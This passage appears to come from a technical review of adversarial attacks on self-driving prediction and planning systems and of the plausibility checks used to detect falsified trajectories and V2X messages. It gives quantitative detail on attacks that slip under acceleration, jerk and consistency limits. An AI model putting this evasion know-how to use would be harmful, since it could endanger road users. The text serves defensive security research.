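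Much smaller changes to the newest position could pass. Because no later position exists yet, shifting it by d adds only d/Δt² to the calculated acceleration, half of what the same shift adds in the middle of a track. At 10 Hz, a sideways shift of 5 cm adds 5 m/s², just under the *Waymax* limit of 6 m/s². If the software derives velocity from positions, the car also gains a false sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, and a forecast that extends this speed is 1.5 m off after three seconds. The shift also adds 50 m/s³ of jerk, which a jerk check would catch if the positions are free enough of noise to use one. Waiting for one more position would make the error more obvious but delay the check by a tenth of a second.

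The study's other attack alters the road map image that both models also receive. Slight pixel changes raised Trajectron++'s ADE from 1.34 to 4.79 m in one example and AgentFormer's from 0.10 to 1.04 m in another. Checks on acceleration, steering and jerk cannot detect this attack, because every trajectory is genuine. The group calls these map changes undetectable, but the one that made the planner stop was far larger. It changed pixel values by 20 units, although their whole range is 1 unit according to the study, so a test for valid pixel values would reject it. Whether a subtle map change can also stop the car remains untested.

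### Tampering with the planner's snapshot

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, moved the attack to the last step before planning and tested it on data from a real vehicle. Their Audi Q8 ran Autoware while driving through three intersections. At each moment, the software summarised the scene in 97 numbers:

- the car's own speed, acceleration, yaw rate (how fast it is turning) and heading
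- its offset and angle relative to the lane, and the lane's curvature
- the position, direction, speed, size, type and distance of each of the ten nearest road users
- ten markers that show which of those ten places contain a real road user

A neural network turned this snapshot into a planned 20-step path for the car itself. The network ran live in an open-loop test, meaning its output never controlled the car. The attack used the network's internal parameters to change any of the 97 numbers by up to 0.05. The group tried three networks, trained in different ways to imitate human driving.

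Without an attack, the final displacement error (FDE) was less than 0.1 m. A one-step attack raised it to 1.9–3.0 m, and a ten-step attack raised it to 5.3–8.0 m. None of the three networks was consistently more robust than the others.

A filter directly after the tracker would not detect these changes, because the tracks are still correct at that point. It would have to check the snapshot itself, but a single snapshot contains no motion history. The attack changes the recorded acceleration by at most 0.05 m/s² and each speed by at most 0.05 m/s, so these values would still pass a range check.

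If the filter stored successive snapshots, it could calculate acceleration from the changing positions. The result then depends on how the 5 cm errors vary over time. At ten snapshots a second, they add the following to a car in steady motion:

| Position error over time | Peak acceleration | Peak jerk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm in the same direction throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Grows evenly to 5 cm over one second | 0.5 m/s² | 5 m/s³ |
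| 5 cm in one snapshot only | 10 m/s² | 150 m/s³ |
| Switches once from +5 to −5 cm | 10 m/s² | 200 m/s³ |
| Alternates between +5 and −5 cm | 20 m/s² | 400 m/s³ |

The attack treats each snapshot separately, so the error could alternate in direction. But the scene changes little in a tenth of a second, and the most damaging direction may stay the same for many snapshots. The error would then be constant and invisible. Mohan and colleagues did not test a check on single snapshots or one over time, and they did not report how the changes varied.

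A check over time would also have to match each car from one snapshot to the next. The snapshot lists road users by distance, without IDs, so two cars can swap places in the list when one overtakes the other.

Simpler checks might catch this attack from one snapshot. The ten markers should be exactly 0 or 1 and the type code should be one of a fixed set of values, but the attack adds fractions to both. The distance to each road user should also match its position, since the software calculates one from the other. The attack changes these values separately, so they can disagree by up to 12 cm. An adaptive attacker would leave the markers and type code unchanged and recalculate the distance. The damage such an attack would still do is unknown, because the group left attacks on selected inputs to future work.

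The attack also applies the same limit of 0.05 to every input regardless of its unit, so some changes are larger than the number suggests. The limit is 5 cm for a position and almost 3 degrees for an angle in radians, but for lane curvature it is enough to turn a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 m. A car that followed this false bend at 10 m/s for two seconds would end up nearly 10 m from where it would have been on the straight lane, a larger error than any in the study. Part of the 8 m error may therefore come from networks whose output was reasonable for the false lane they were given. Testing the lane inputs separately would show how much.

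### Smooth paths that leave the lane

The wrong paths often stayed kinematically smooth while leaving the lane or missing the exit of a turn, so checks on the car's own plan could miss them. If the 20 steps cover two seconds, ending 8 m from the correct position requires a steady extra acceleration of only 4 m/s², and following the false bend at 10 m/s requires 5 m/s² sideways. Both are well within the default limit of 9.8 m/s² in Autoware's trajectory checker. Some of the paths curved excessively, so such a check might stop a few of them, but the group did not count how many.

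*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) reports better numbers on this point. It tests an attack called DERAIL on four planners that work directly from camera images and the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate. Each planner starts with a fixed set of candidate paths, scores them with a neural network and chooses the highest-scoring one. One of the four refines its candidates slightly first.

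These planners pose a more basic problem for a trajectory filter. One network turns the images into an internal map of numerical features, and the scoring network uses those features directly. Other cars influence the scores, but the planner doesn't need a list of their positions over time, so there may be no track for calculating acceleration or curvature. A designer could run a separate detector and tracker and filter their output, but this would not protect the planner, which would still use the altered images. Not every learned planner has this problem, since Autoware's diffusion planner takes tracked objects as input.

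DERAIL changes each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see. Its search favours paths that continue forward regardless of traffic, leave the road or brake suddenly. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, it caused collisions in 26% to 51% of scenarios. NAVSIM also checks whether the chosen path exceeds comfort limits on acceleration and jerk, and records how often it does. This check amounts to a strict filter on the planner's output. The last column below subtracts the discomfort rate from the collision rate, which gives the lowest possible collision rate if a filter rejected every uncomfortable path and always replaced it with a safe one.

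| Planner | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, attacked | Uncomfortable paths, attacked | Collisions left after filtering, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 3.8% | 34.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 18.9% | 31.8% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 8.2% | 36.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 43.3% | 0% |

For three of the four planners, a filter on the car's own acceleration and jerk would leave collisions in about a third of scenarios. This is unsurprising, because a car can drive smoothly into a stationary one. For GTRS-Dense, the filter could prevent anywhere from none to all of the collisions, because the figures don't show whether the uncomfortable paths were the ones that crashed.

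The pixel attack needs access to the camera feed and the planner's internal parameters. The group also simulated a printed patch on another vehicle, which needs no access to the feed once the attacker has designed it. Across all the driving logs they tested, one patch per planner raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% but GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%.

Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a safety filter between the scoring network and the controls. Based on these figures, the filter should check the chosen path against obstacles and road edges, using a source other than the attacked image to locate them.

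### Comparing independent sources

A test that checks only motion will accept a false trajectory that moves like a real one. A second measurement of the same quantity can still expose it, because the attacker has to falsify both measurements in the same way. Shen, Luo and colleagues tested this approach in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) with LD3, a defence that protects the self-driving car's estimate of its own position.

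The attacker sends false GPS signals. The car combines GPS with lidar and motion sensors, which normally limits their effect, but an earlier attack called FusionRipper can still shift the combined position estimate metres to one side. The car's controller then steers to correct an offset that doesn't exist, so the car heads for the edge of its lane while the estimate shows it in the centre.

Such an error also shifts the perceived trajectories of other vehicles. If the self-driving car's estimate of its own position is 2 m off, every car around it appears 2 m from its true place on the map, perhaps in a different lane. The drift is too slow for a motion check to detect. The fastest FusionRipper recording the group used took ten seconds to reach 2 m, which requires a steady acceleration of only 0.04 m/s².

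LD3 compares two measurements of the car's distance from the lane centre, one from the position estimate and a map, and the other from a camera that detects the lane lines. It tracks the difference with CUSUM, the running total that Guo and Su's detector applies to forecast errors. At each step, LD3 adds the size of the difference minus a constant that allows for ordinary disagreement. If the constant is 0.3 m, a steady difference of 0.5 m adds 0.2 m to the total at each step.

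LD3 detected every attack in 562 attack traces from Korean city streets and highways, with no false positives. It detected them at an average deviation of less than 0.5 m, before the car touched a lane line. The group also ran SAVIOR, a detector that compares sensor readings with a physical model of the vehicle, on the same traces, and it did only slightly better than random guessing. They suspect that real driving is too varied to model precisely enough to reveal a deviation of one or two metres.

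These rates come from traces of real sensor data, but the group calculated the attack's effect on lane detection by adding the deviation to the normal output, not by recording a drifting car. In normal driving, the two measurements never differed by more than 0.6 m, though worn or confusing lane lines could increase that. The group also tested LD3 in Apollo in a simulator, where it again made no errors, and on a small vehicle in a parking lot. The vehicle drove at only 2 and 4 m/s along a straight lane the group had marked. LD3 detected the attack at a deviation of about 0.5 m, and the vehicle stopped within 0.1 m of the lane centre.

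When the car braked hard but still relied on its false position, more than 75% of attacks on one set of highway traces succeeded despite being correctly detected. LD3 instead blends the two measurements as the car stops, giving less weight to whichever shows the larger deviation. With this response, no attack reached its goal, and only four of the 562 cars crossed a lane line at any point.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who falsified both the position estimate and the lane detection could defeat LD3. They consider this difficult because known attacks on lane detection use patterns placed on the road, and a FusionRipper attacker can't predict where the position estimate will fail. LD3 also needs visible lane lines, though only 15 of 1,813 attacks in the original FusionRipper data succeeded where there were none. It can't react until the car has drifted a little. Lane lines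 only show sideways position, so LD3 also can't detect when the car is further along the road than its position estimate indicates.

The same principle could protect other vehicles' tracks, for example by comparing their positions from camera data with those from lidar or radar. This might expose the painted car, whose pattern affects only cameras, but Ju and colleagues note that attacks on a single sensor have also fooled systems that combine several. The comparison would also have to be more precise than LD3's, whose two measurements sometimes differ by almost 0.6 m in normal driving. The painted car's false shift averaged only 0.52 m by the third frame, when the planner had often already braked.

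## Plausibility checks on messages between vehicles

LD3 works because the attacker doesn't control its second measurement. A car that learns about another vehicle by radio often has no second measurement, because the other vehicle may be out of its sensors' view. Connected vehicles send radio messages about ten times a second, giving their acceleration as well as their position, speed and heading. Researchers call the detection of false reports misbehaviour detection, and many of their methods amount to plausibility filters. The European standards body ETSI (2020) lists plausibility checks on these messages among its use cases.

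### What a signature proves

Under IEEE 1609.2, the security standard for these messages, an authority issues each vehicle a certificate containing a public key. The vehicle signs every message with the matching private key. The receiver uses the public key to confirm that the certificate's holder sent the message and that nobody has changed it.

The signature covers whatever numbers the sender entered, so it is still valid if a certified car signs a position 50 m from where it is. *Misbehavior Detection and Prevention in Connected, Automated Driving* (Kargl, 2021) makes this point about insiders, meaning attackers who hold valid keys. A car with a broken sensor also signs false data.

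Vehicles also change certificates from time to time to avoid being tracked. The receiver therefore learns that a certified vehicle sent the message, but not which one. After a change, the car looks like a new one, so a filter that relies on history has no earlier messages to check against.

### The standard checks

Suppose a message at time t gives position p(t), speed v(t) and acceleration a(t), and the sender's previous message came Δt earlier. The simplest checks limit single values:

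v(t) ≤ v_max and |a(t)| ≤ a_max

The next two compare values that should agree. The first tests the change in position against the reported speed, and the second tests the change in speed against the reported acceleration:

| ‖p(t) − p(t−1)‖ / Δt − v(t) | ≤ ε_v

| (v(t) − v(t−1)) / Δt − a(t) | ≤ ε_a

Here ε_v and ε_a are tolerances. They can't be zero, partly because an honest car's speed changes between messages. If it brakes steadily at rate b, its average speed over the interval is ½bΔt higher than the speed it reports at the end. At 4 m/s², the difference is 0.2 m/s with ten messages a second and 2 m/s with one. Comparing the position change with the average of the two reported speeds would remove this error when braking is steady.

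The checks also need some tolerance for rounding in the message format. The American format gives position in steps of a ten-millionth of a degree, about 1.1 cm from north to south, and speed in steps of 0.02 m/s. At ten messages a second, rounding alone can change an acceleration calculated from positions by up to 2.2 m/s², but it changes one calculated from reported speeds by at most 0.2 m/s². A filter should therefore use the reported speeds for its acceleration and jerk checks, and use the positions to check the speeds.

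The position check also has a gap, because it compares speeds but not directions. If a car reports 13 m/s while its positions also slide sideways at 1 m/s, the speed implied by those positions is 13.04 m/s, only 0.04 m/s above the reported speed. With a tolerance of 2.5 m/s, the sideways slide could reach 8.4 m/s without failing the check. Comparing the direction of movement with the reported heading closes most of this gap, since even a 1 m/s slide turns the direction of movement by more than 4 degrees.

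### Results on VeReMi

Until 2018, research groups mostly tested such checks in their own simulations, which made results hard to compare. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) introduced a shared dataset of simulated messages from part of Luxembourg's road network. It contains 225 runs of 100 seconds, each with 35 to 519 vehicles. Each vehicle sends one message a second and has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being an attacker. All attackers in a run use the same attack, one of five that falsify position.

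The group tested four simple checks. The first compares the change in a sender's position with its reported speed, with tolerances from 2.5 to 25 m/s. The second flags any sender that claims to be further away than radio normally reaches, and the third flags a sender that has moved less than a minimum distance since its last message. The fourth flags an unknown sender that first appears close by, and it did not outperform the others in any scenario. The group presents precision and recall mainly as curves, so the table summarises their written assessment of the first three checks.

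| What the attacker reports | Radio range | Position against speed | Minimum movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed position every time | good | poor | good |
| Its true position plus a fixed offset of 292 m | poor, varies with the receiver's location | very poor | no better than chance |
| A random position anywhere in the area | good | good | detects nothing |
| A random position up to 300 m away in each direction | weaker | good | detects nothing |
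| Normal driving, then the same position repeatedly | weak | good at tight tolerances | good, best in dense traffic |

Random positions are easy to catch because they jump from one message to the next. In the fourth attack, consecutive random offsets are about 310 m apart on average, so a car in city traffic appears to travel at hundreds of metres per second. Even with a tolerance of 25 m/s, only about one pair of messages in 80 would look consistent by chance for a car driving at 13 m/s.

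The fixed offset cancels when a check subtracts one position from the next, so the reported car moves exactly as the real one does. The minimum-movement check had a precision of 0.3 at every threshold, which is no better than flagging messages at random, since 30% of the vehicles were attackers. The comparison with speed gave similar results. Only the radio-range check could detect this attack, and only when the offset puts the reported position beyond the range limit. If the receiver is 200 m from the real car, the false position could be anywhere from 92 to 492 m from the receiver, so a 500 m limit would always accept it.

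The speed comparison did poorly against the fixed position for a different reason. It also flagged honest cars braking for traffic lights. The group attributes this partly to the low message rate. By the formula above, firm braking at 4 m/s² causes a mismatch of 2 m/s at one message a second. If the receiver misses a message, the mismatch rises to 4 m/s, which exceeds the tightest tolerance they tested, 2.5 m/s. The check should raise far fewer false alarms at ten messages a second, so it would probably work better in a real car than these results suggest.

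Van der Heijden and colleagues also measured how evenly the errors were spread across receivers. For the fixed false position, the radio-range check's misses were concentrated among a few vehicles near that position, because it was within their radio range. These vehicles are also the most likely to brake for a car that isn't there, so a high average detection rate could hide the failures that matter most. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Misbehavior Detection* argues more broadly that precision and recall over individual messages do not support valid conclusions about a detector's real-world effect.

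### Later versions of the dataset

The original attacks are cruder than those in earlier sections. They shift reported positions by hundreds of metres, and nobody optimised them to mislead a prediction model. According to VeReMi's *Datasets*, the first version also had no model of sensor error, which makes honest messages unrealistically accurate.

*VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added sensor errors and new attacks. The VeReMi project lists false speeds, delayed messages, replays of recorded data, and Sybil attacks, in which one sender poses as many vehicles, among the new attacks. Consistency checks can catch a false speed. If a car reports its true positions but adds a constant 5 m/s to its speed, the position check finds a mismatch of 5 m/s in every message. Comparing the change in speed with the acceleration finds nothing, because the constant cancels.

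The third version of VeReMi, VeReMi NextGen (2026), was the first to include false acceleration. It simulates traffic in Ingolstadt with cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, and its 15 attacks include feigned braking, multiplied acceleration and reversed heading. The VeReMi project reports that these attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version.

In NextGen, a message counts as an attack only if at least one value deviates by more than a set threshold. A filter can therefore miss every false value below the threshold and still get a perfect score, so results on this dataset can't show how well a filter handles subtle attacks. The threshold makes sense for training a detector, which can't be expected to find deviations smaller than ordinary sensor error.

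### Offsets, drifts and invented paths

A false position offset of only 3.5 m can be dangerous, because it puts a car in the next lane. This offset cancels in the same way as one of 292 m, and it is far too small for a radio-range check to detect. It is visible only when it begins, as a jump, and an attacker can hide the jump by starting before the receiver comes within range or just after a change of certificate.

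An attacker who wants to introduce the offset later can do so gradually. The position check uses one pair of messages at a time and doesn't carry over earlier mismatches, so a tolerance of 2.5 m/s lets the reported position move up to 2.5 m further each second from where the reported speeds would put the car. After ten seconds the gap can reach 25 m without any pair of messages failing the check. Adding up the mismatches, as CUSUM does, would expose this drift unless the attacker also adjusted the reported speeds to match.

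A fully invented path is the hardest case. Yang, Ying and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection Against GPS Spoofing Attacks on Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), give an example at a roundabout. A car in the inner lane falsely reports a smooth change to the outer lane, which would take it across the path of a car waiting to enter. The waiting car, which relies only on messages, issues a collision warning. The attack starts less than four seconds before the two would meet and is designed to keep acceleration and changes of heading small. Moving 3.5 m sideways in four seconds and finishing with no sideways speed needs only about 0.9 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so no reasonable range check would flag it.

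Yang and colleagues' method uses knowledge of the road to detect the invented path. It learns a model of normal driving from recorded trajectories, predicts what a normal driver would do next, and compares the prediction with the reported path. Drivers may not change lanes in this roundabout, so the reported lane change stands out even though the motion is gentle. Yang and colleagues report that the method detected almost all attacks in time, with few false alarms, on one dataset from this type of roundabout and another of ordinary driving. The method needs past trajectories to learn from, and an invented path that followed the usual lanes would presumably be much harder to catch.

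### Driving features in place of speed-and-location checks

Ying, Feng and colleagues argue in *WIP: Modeling and Detecting Falsified Vehicle Trajectories Under Data Spoofing Attacks* (VehicleSec symposium, 2024) that checks of speed against location cannot identify attacks that account for vehicle dynamics. They modelled two such attacks. In the first, a car approaching a traffic light reports an unnecessary slowdown so that the signal controller keeps the light green longer than needed. The reported path keeps a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind. The second attack imitates the sideways drift that FusionRipper causes, with small fluctuations around the lane centre followed by a deviation that grows exponentially.

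Ying and colleagues did not run a plausibility check on these paths but planned that comparison as future work, so their claim rests on reasoning. The reasoning is sound for the false slowdown, because the positions, speeds and accelerations all come from one vehicle model and agree with one another. It is less certain for the drift. The fluctuations in the drift's first stage have a standard deviation of 4.8 cm. If the simulation draws a new value independently every 0.1 s, they imply lateral accelerations of around 12 m/s², which a range check would flag. The check might not flag them if they change more slowly.

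They instead classify whole trajectories by how the car drives. They defined 13 features, such as average speed, the variation in acceleration, how fast the heading changes, and how far the gap to the car ahead differs from a normal following distance. A selection procedure then picked the most useful features for each type of classifier. They trained the classifiers on 80% of 1,000 normal and 740 attack trajectories, all simulated on one stretch of highway with a traffic light, and tested them on the rest.

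The SVM classified 97.7% of trajectories correctly. It missed 1 of 145 attacks (0.7%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 203 normal trajectories (3.4%). A decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees, made no errors. All three models also flagged all 2,957 trajectories from six types of attack that were not in the training data, including random positions, high acceleration and false emergency braking.

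These results are much better than any in the earlier tests of detectors, but the features are familiar. The SVM used average speed, average rate of heading change, maximum acceleration and the standard deviation of acceleration, which is the square root of the variance used in Zhang and colleagues' variability check. The trees needed only average speed and the variation in heading rate. So the study supports simple statistics over a whole trajectory more than it counts against plausibility filters in general.

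The test is also easy in some respects. Simulated drivers follow a fixed model and vary less than real ones, which probably explains how two features could separate the classes perfectly. On real roads, many honest drivers are slow or wander within their lane. The classifier also needs the entire trajectory, so its result may be useful in a later investigation but comes too late for deciding whether to brake.

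### Changes inside the tolerance

In *Adversarial Attacks on Plausibility Checks in V2X Security* (MobiSec, a mobile security conference, 2025), Park, Park and Jeon tested whether small falsehoods could pass both the plausibility checks and a learned detector that followed them. V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, is the general term for this kind of communication. The study used VeReMi data with 19 attack types, resampled to ten messages a second.

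The range check limits speed to 40 m/s, acceleration to 7 m/s² and jerk to 15 m/s³. A consistency check then compares the reported lateral acceleration with speed times turning rate, which should be equal, and allows a difference of 5 m/s². This allowance is wide enough that a car moving at 10 m/s could report no lateral acceleration while turning on a radius of 20 m.

The checks performed badly even when no one tried to evade them. They blocked 79% of attack messages, letting through 9,286 of 45,200, but they also had a false positive rate of 79%, letting through only 11,543 of 54,800 normal messages. Failing the checks therefore gives almost no information about whether a message is false, although Park and colleagues call them an effective initial filter because of the attack messages they blocked. Jerk caused 98.4% of the failures in the range check. At ten messages a second, a jerk of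 15 m/s³ corresponds to an unexpected speed change of only 0.15 m/s between messages, and the group says simulated accelerations are more abrupt than real ones. The study's counts are also inconsistent. It reports that 33,100 messages passed the second check, which runs only on messages that passed the first, but the two groups above total 20,829.

When a collision is close, the attack makes small changes to the reported speed, acceleration and turning rate, keeping the values within the checks' limits. After the changes, 99.8% of 3,250 messages passed. This pass rate is weak evidence of how well the filter works, because the procedure only alters messages that already pass and discards changes that would fail. The attack is a practical example of searching inside the accepted set, as discussed earlier.

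The more interesting result concerns the learned detectors, which had trained on messages that passed the checks:

| Detector | Recall before | Recall after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.7% | 42.2% | 0.999 | 0.832 |
| Random forest | 76% | 73% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Simple neural network | 7% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences, examined one second of messages at a time. It was the only detector that worked before the attack. The other two were barely better than guessing, so they could hardly get worse. The drop for the LSTM is large, especially since the published procedure doesn't consult the detector when choosing its changes. An attacker who did might do more damage. However, the AUC was still 0.83, so a lower threshold would recover some of the lost recall but cause more false alarms.

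The study's claim that the attack hid every dangerous situation is harder to accept. Park and colleagues base it on time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it closes. They report that the attack raised the average from 2.79 to 9.80 s. However, the changes in reported speed averaged only about 0.08 m/s. A change that small could have this effect on a typical case only if the cars were 30 cm apart and closing at about 0.1 m/s. The median after the attack was exactly 10 s, which is both the maximum the researchers allowed and the value they assigned when cars weren't closing at all. The increase may therefore come from how they computed the times. The drop in the LSTM's recall doesn't depend on this calculation.

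### From messages to tracked vehicles

Some of these findings apply directly to a filter on the car's own tracks. The sampling rate changes the results, a check on one pair of values at a time misses slow drift, and a jerk limit that is too tight for the data flags nearly every vehicle. The detection rates don't transfer, because most VeReMi attacks are crude and the message checks can use values that a tracker doesn't have.

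Messages help mainly because they state speed and acceleration, so the filter needn't calculate them from noisy positions. If an honest car's sensors are accurate, its reported acceleration should be much less noisy than a tracker's estimate. But a dishonest sender also chooses the values it reports. If it computes its path with a vehicle model, as in Schumann and colleagues' control-space attack, it can fill in matching speeds and accelerations and pass every consistency check exactly. Against such a sender, the consistency checks add almost nothing to the range check.

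A careful sender can't control what the receiver's own sensors detect. Kargl describes an attack on a platoon, a line of cars that follow one another closely and share their acceleration by radio. One car falsely reports braking at 30 m/s², about three times gravity. Any range check would catch that value, but a report of 6 m/s² would be plausible, and it would also be consistent if the reported speeds and positions matched it. The car's reported position would then be 3 m behind its real one after one second and 12 m behind after two. The car directly behind could detect this with radar, though perhaps not before it had started to brake. A car further back, or one waiting behind a building, would have no way to check.

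The possible responses also differ, because an authority can revoke the certificate of a vehicle that sends false data but has no equivalent for a tracked car that drives oddly. Revocation takes too long to help in a platoon, so Kargl also presents faster options, from dropping suspicious messages to passing a suspicion score to the cruise controller, which adjusts to it. In simulation, the score made an attacked platoon both safer and more efficient, but the designers still had to trade safety against efficiency. *Physics joins AI* (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2026) combines a check of physical coherence with a learned detector and adds a protocol for safely breaking up the platoon when suspicion arises. A planner could use a suspicion score for tracked vehicles in the same way, leaving more room around a flagged car while still treating it as real.

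## False alarms in ordinary traffic

A planner can leave extra room around flagged vehicles only if there are few of them. Non-adversarial vehicles trigger alarms when measurement errors make ordinary driving look impossible, and when their drivers brake or swerve violently.

### How position errors become acceleration errors

Suppose every measured position has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The filter calculates acceleration from three positions with weights 1, −2 and 1, and jerk from four positions with weights 1, −3, 3 and −1. The squared weights add up to 6 and 20, so the standard deviations of the resulting errors are:

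acceleration error = √6 σ / Δt²

jerk error = √20 σ / Δt³

*Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting, 2008) derives the first formula. The table shows values calculated from both formulas, assuming a position error of 0.1 m.

| Positions per second | Acceleration error | Jerk error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 m/s² | 447 m/s³ |
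| 5 | 6.1 m/s² | 56 m/s³ |
| 2 | 1.0 m/s² | 3.6 m/s³ |

When positions are recorded ten times a second, position error would push about 80% of the acceleration values for a car driving at constant speed over the *Waymax* limit of 6 m/s². The error would have to fall to about 8 mm for that limit to be three standard deviations from zero, and to about 1 mm for a jerk limit of 15 m/s³ to meet the same standard.

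Real position errors may exceed the assumed 0.1 m. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Proof of Concept for the Trajectory-Level Validation Framework for Traffic Simulation Models* describes a test car that located neighbouring vehicles to within about three feet (0.9 m). However, any constant part of such an error cancels when the filter subtracts positions.

Real errors are not independent, however, and this makes a large difference. Punzo (2014), in *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns*, compared raw NGSIM highway tracks with reconstructed versions and found position errors with a standard deviation of 0.52 m. By the formula, errors of that size at 10 Hz would put about 97% of accelerations outside the range from −5 to 3 m/s², but the actual share was about 20%. The errors were correlated over time. They also did not follow a normal distribution,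 so a few very large ones may account for much of the 0.52 m.

If position errors one step apart have correlation ρ₁ and those two steps apart have correlation ρ₂, the 6 in the formula becomes 6 − 8ρ₁ + 2ρ₂. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.81, the acceleration error is about a quarter of what it would be if the position errors were independent. For an assumed position error of 0.1 m at 10 Hz, the acceleration error is still 6.5 m/s².

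### Implausible values in recorded traffic

For years, traffic researchers have counted implausible values in recordings of ordinary traffic, because they need clean acceleration data to model how people drive. There are no known attacks on these vehicles, so each implausible value roughly counts as a false alarm.

NGSIM's tracks come from cameras on tall buildings beside highways. Thiemann and colleagues found that two thirds of the accelerations in its first release were at or beyond ±3 m/s². In the later I-80 and US-101 recordings, the share was about 10%. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports just over 11% in one US-101 file. Some drivers do brake harder than 3 m/s², but these data contain cars that seem to switch between hard braking and hard acceleration several times a second. The crudest position-space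 attacks look the same, so a variability check would have trouble distinguishing them from these recordings.

Tracks from self-driving cars' sensors are much cleaner. *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* (Punzo, Borzacchiello and Ciuffo, 2011) developed methods for auditing trajectory recordings. Later studies took a common set of limits from it: acceleration between −8 and 5 m/s², jerk within ±15 m/s³, and no more than one change in the sign of jerk per second. *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) applied these limits to cars following one another on straight roads in Palo Alto, and *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Waymo's self-driving cars at junctions.

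| Recording | Values derived from | Acceleration limits | Implausible accelerations | Implausible jerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, first release | positions | ±3 m/s² | about 67% | not given |
| NGSIM, I-80 and US-101 | positions | ±3 m/s² | about 10% | not given |
| NGSIM, I-80 (Punzo) | not stated | −5 to 3 m/s² | about 20% | not given |
| Lyft, human drivers | speeds | −8 to 5 m/s² | 0.226% | 0.656% |
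| Lyft, self-driving cars | positions | −8 to 5 m/s² | 0.004% | 1.007% |
| Waymo, car-following | positions | not given | not given | 5.3% |
| Waymo, car-following | speeds | not given | not given | 0.439% |
| Waymo, self-driving cars at junctions | speeds | −8 to 5 m/s² | 0.01% to 0.24% | 0.22% to 9.26% |

The two Waymo car-following rows cover the same recordings, but the share of implausible jerks is twelve times higher when jerk is calculated from positions instead of the supplied speeds. *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also reports that differentiating Waymo's positions gives speeds and accelerations inconsistent with the rest of the data. A consistency check with a tight tolerance would therefore flag unaltered tracks.

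At junctions, false alarms would cluster in turns, where a forecast matters most. When the car stopped at a traffic light, 0.22% of jerk values were implausible, compared with 9.26% in left turns at lights and 8.72% in right turns. These figures come from the self-driving cars' tracks of their own motion, which should be more accurate than their tracks of other vehicles. A car designed for passengers seems unlikely to jerk that hard in almost a tenth of its samples, so measurement or processing errors probably cause most of the implausible values.

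The rule on sign changes does far worse. At junctions, jerk changed sign more than once in 97 to 99% of one-second windows, and in 60 to 73% even after denoising. A filter that counted sign changes to catch jagged attacks would need to allow many more than one per second.

These percentages are for individual values, but a filter flags a whole trajectory if any value in it is implausible. A two-second trajectory sampled at 10 Hz has 17 jerk values. If implausible values occurred independently, Lyft's 0.656% would give a false positive rate of 11% per trajectory, and Waymo's 5.3% would give 60%. One bad position affects four consecutive jerk values, so errors tend to cluster and the true rates are probably lower.

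Some false alarms come from the software that prepares the data. In the Lyft recordings, every 25-second scene starts and ends with a speed of zero. Li, Jiao and colleagues suspect these zeros were added to mark the boundaries. A filter would register this as an instant stop. The type of sensor also matters. *trajdata* (2023), which presents a software tool for reading many trajectory datasets, reports long tails of high acceleration and jerk in Waymo and Lyft, while several datasets from fixed cameras and drones cluster tightly around smooth motion. A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another, even at the same sampling rate.

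### What smoothing removes

Raw positions at 10 Hz are too noisy to check directly, so the filter has to smooth them first. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025), for example, averages GPS tracks over one second before applying the limits of −8 to 5 m/s² for acceleration and ±15 m/s³ for jerk.

The number of alarms that remain can depend on the method used to reconstruct the trajectory. *Reconstructing Transit Vehicle Trajectory Using High-Resolution GPS Data* (2023) applied four methods to the same bus GPS data and counted accelerations outside the normal range for a bus, roughly −2.4 to 1.7 m/s². The share outside that range varied from 0% to 5.3% depending on the method.

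Averaging positions reduces noise but can also hide an attack. If the filter replaces each position with the average of ten, independent position errors of 0.1 m at 10 Hz produce an acceleration error of 2 m/s² instead of 24 m/s². But an attack that shifts one position by half a metre then produces a peak of only 5 m/s² instead of 100 m/s², which stays under a limit of 6 m/s². Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of 12 and the attack by a factor of 20, so this attack becomes harder to distinguish from noise. Jerk is still unusable, because its error only falls to 35 m/s³, more than twice the limit.

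The hidden jump is harmless only if the prediction model also receives the smoothed track, where the jump shrinks from half a metre to 5 cm. If the filter checks a smoothed copy but the model uses the original, smoothing helps the attacker. Smoothing protects less against a slow control-space attack, because that attack also changes the smoothed track.

Large outliers need separate treatment, because averaging spreads the error in a bad position to its neighbours instead of removing it. In *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, Montanino and Punzo first cut out the stretches with impossible accelerations and rebuild them from the surrounding motion, then filter the remaining noise. On a live track, the first step would be a range check that also repairs the data, so it would erase a crude attack without anyone having to decide whether an attack had occurred.

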